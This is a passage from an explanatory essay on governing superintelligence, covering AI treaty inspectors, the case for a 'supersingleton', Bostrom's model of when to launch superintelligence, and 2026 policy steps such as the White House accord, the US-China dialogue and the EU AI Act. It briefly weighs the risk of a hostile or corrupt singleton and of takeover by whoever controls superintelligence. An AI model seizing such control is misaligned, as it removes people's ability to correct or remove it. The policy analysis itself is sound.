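AI could also make treaties easier to verify. States often refuse inspections because the inspectors might be spies. Two rivals could jointly build an AI inspector, let it examine everything in a laboratory, have it report only whether the laboratory had broken the treaty, and then erase it. Such an inspector might detect better algorithms, which satellites cannot, provided that both sides could check that nobody had tampered with it.

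If one aligned superintelligence became much stronger than its rivals, it could form a singleton and enforce the treaties itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, lists better coordination and more competent government among the possible benefits of advanced AI, and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers.

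The same abilities could make abuse permanent. If an oppressive world government had a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it would last 50 years on average. If superintelligence cut that chance to 0.01 per cent, the average would be 10,000 years.

### Which has to come first?

New technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack, and some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that the spread of this power also weakens states' ability to enforce their laws. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape for now is a "supersingleton", which a friendly superintelligence would run on the basis of a "post-singularity social contract". If Torres is right, even someone who worries mainly about terrorists has a strong reason to work on alignment.

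Torres may be wrong that states are losing control. Bostrom sees a strong trend towards more state surveillance, at least in the physical world, though encryption makes the trend less clear online. Attackers and police could both become more powerful, and it is unclear who would gain more.

The proposal also looks circular. Developers need time to make a superintelligence friendly, and a race may not give them enough. Stopping the race takes strong global governance, but the world doesn't have that, and the proposal relies on the superintelligence to provide it.

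Making superintelligence safely takes much less governance than stabilizing every possible vulnerability. An agreement to slow the race to build it would have to bind a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies, most of which use large, conspicuous data centres. It would not require everyone to wear a camera. The agreement could also be temporary, and present AI systems could help with inspections. However, it would get harder to enforce if better algorithms allowed smaller groups to build superintelligence on cheaper computers.

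*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some challenges will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, so people can't simply leave them to it. It gives agreements to share power as an example. Torres's social contract probably can't be left to a superintelligence either. Each side might accept a fair division of power while it still fears losing the race, but once one side has a singleton, it would no longer have that reason to bargain.

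The case for a supersingleton also depends on how likely it is to go wrong. If civilization faced a 30 per cent chance of devastation without a supersingleton and no chance with one, building it would reduce the risk only if the chance of it being hostile or corrupt was below 30 per cent. If a bad singleton would be ten times as bad as devastation, because nobody could ever remove it, that chance would have to be below 3 per cent.

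### The price of waiting

Even if delaying superintelligence makes it safer, some people will die during the delay whom it could have saved. In an endnote to his 2019 paper, Bostrom describes the "bleeding world hypothesis", that the world is already losing value at a substantial rate. People are dying of old age and disease, and many others suffer in ways that better technology could prevent. Somebody who gave these losses enough weight could consider them a bigger problem than black balls.

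About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). At that rate, it takes about 19 years for ordinary deaths to reach 1.2 billion, the number that would count as the devastation of civilization. These deaths don't bring down the economy as a sudden catastrophe would, and superintelligence might not prevent them. But someone who proposes delaying superintelligence by several decades should take them into account.

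Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

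(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent.

That figure compares launching now with never launching. Someone who can wait for a safer launch should insist on much better odds. Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, and people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from other causes each year. Waiting one year raises a person's chance of being alive after the launch from 50 to about 58 per cent (0.975 × 0.6). Further waiting helps until the risk falls below about 11 per cent, which takes seven years. The person's chance is then about 75 per cent, and more delay would reduce it.

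In Bostrom's own, more detailed model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. The delay is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon disappears, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future usually makes the best delay longer, since the extra centuries of life then count for less.

These results consider only the interests of people alive today. In the same example, someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and who put the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1 per cent a year, would wait about 21 years instead of seven. Bostrom left that perspective for later work, and said in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that the narrower focus on people alive today is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom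 nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a system is capable enough, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly organized pause could do more harm than good. In the example, the seven-year wait is worthwhile only because the risk keeps falling. If careful developers stopped while careless ones caught up, the risk might not fall, and people would die during the wait without any gain in safety. The deaths that occur during a delay are therefore also a reason to want governance strong enough to make a pause useful.

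### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers today's AI. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

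The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry.

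Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The accord was still voluntary on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to have their internal teams and auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the end of January. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, should report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

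The accord could embarrass careless companies, and perhaps expose them to lawsuits if they break public promises, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims include sharing good methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. A warning channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not show either government whether the other was secretly speeding up its AI development.

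US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so he seems unlikely to accept an international body that could inspect American laboratories.

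The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and order developers to reduce serious risks or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts military systems and mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it could not stop a government elsewhere from building a superintelligence for its own use.

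All three arrangements leave the world in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. Even the narrower agreement needed to slow a race would require inspectors to visit data centres in both the United States and China, and neither country has accepted them. Some politicians want to go straight to a ban. In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence, according to VOA. Such a law, like the American ban on nuclear physics in Bostrom's story of Szilard, would not bind developers in other countries.
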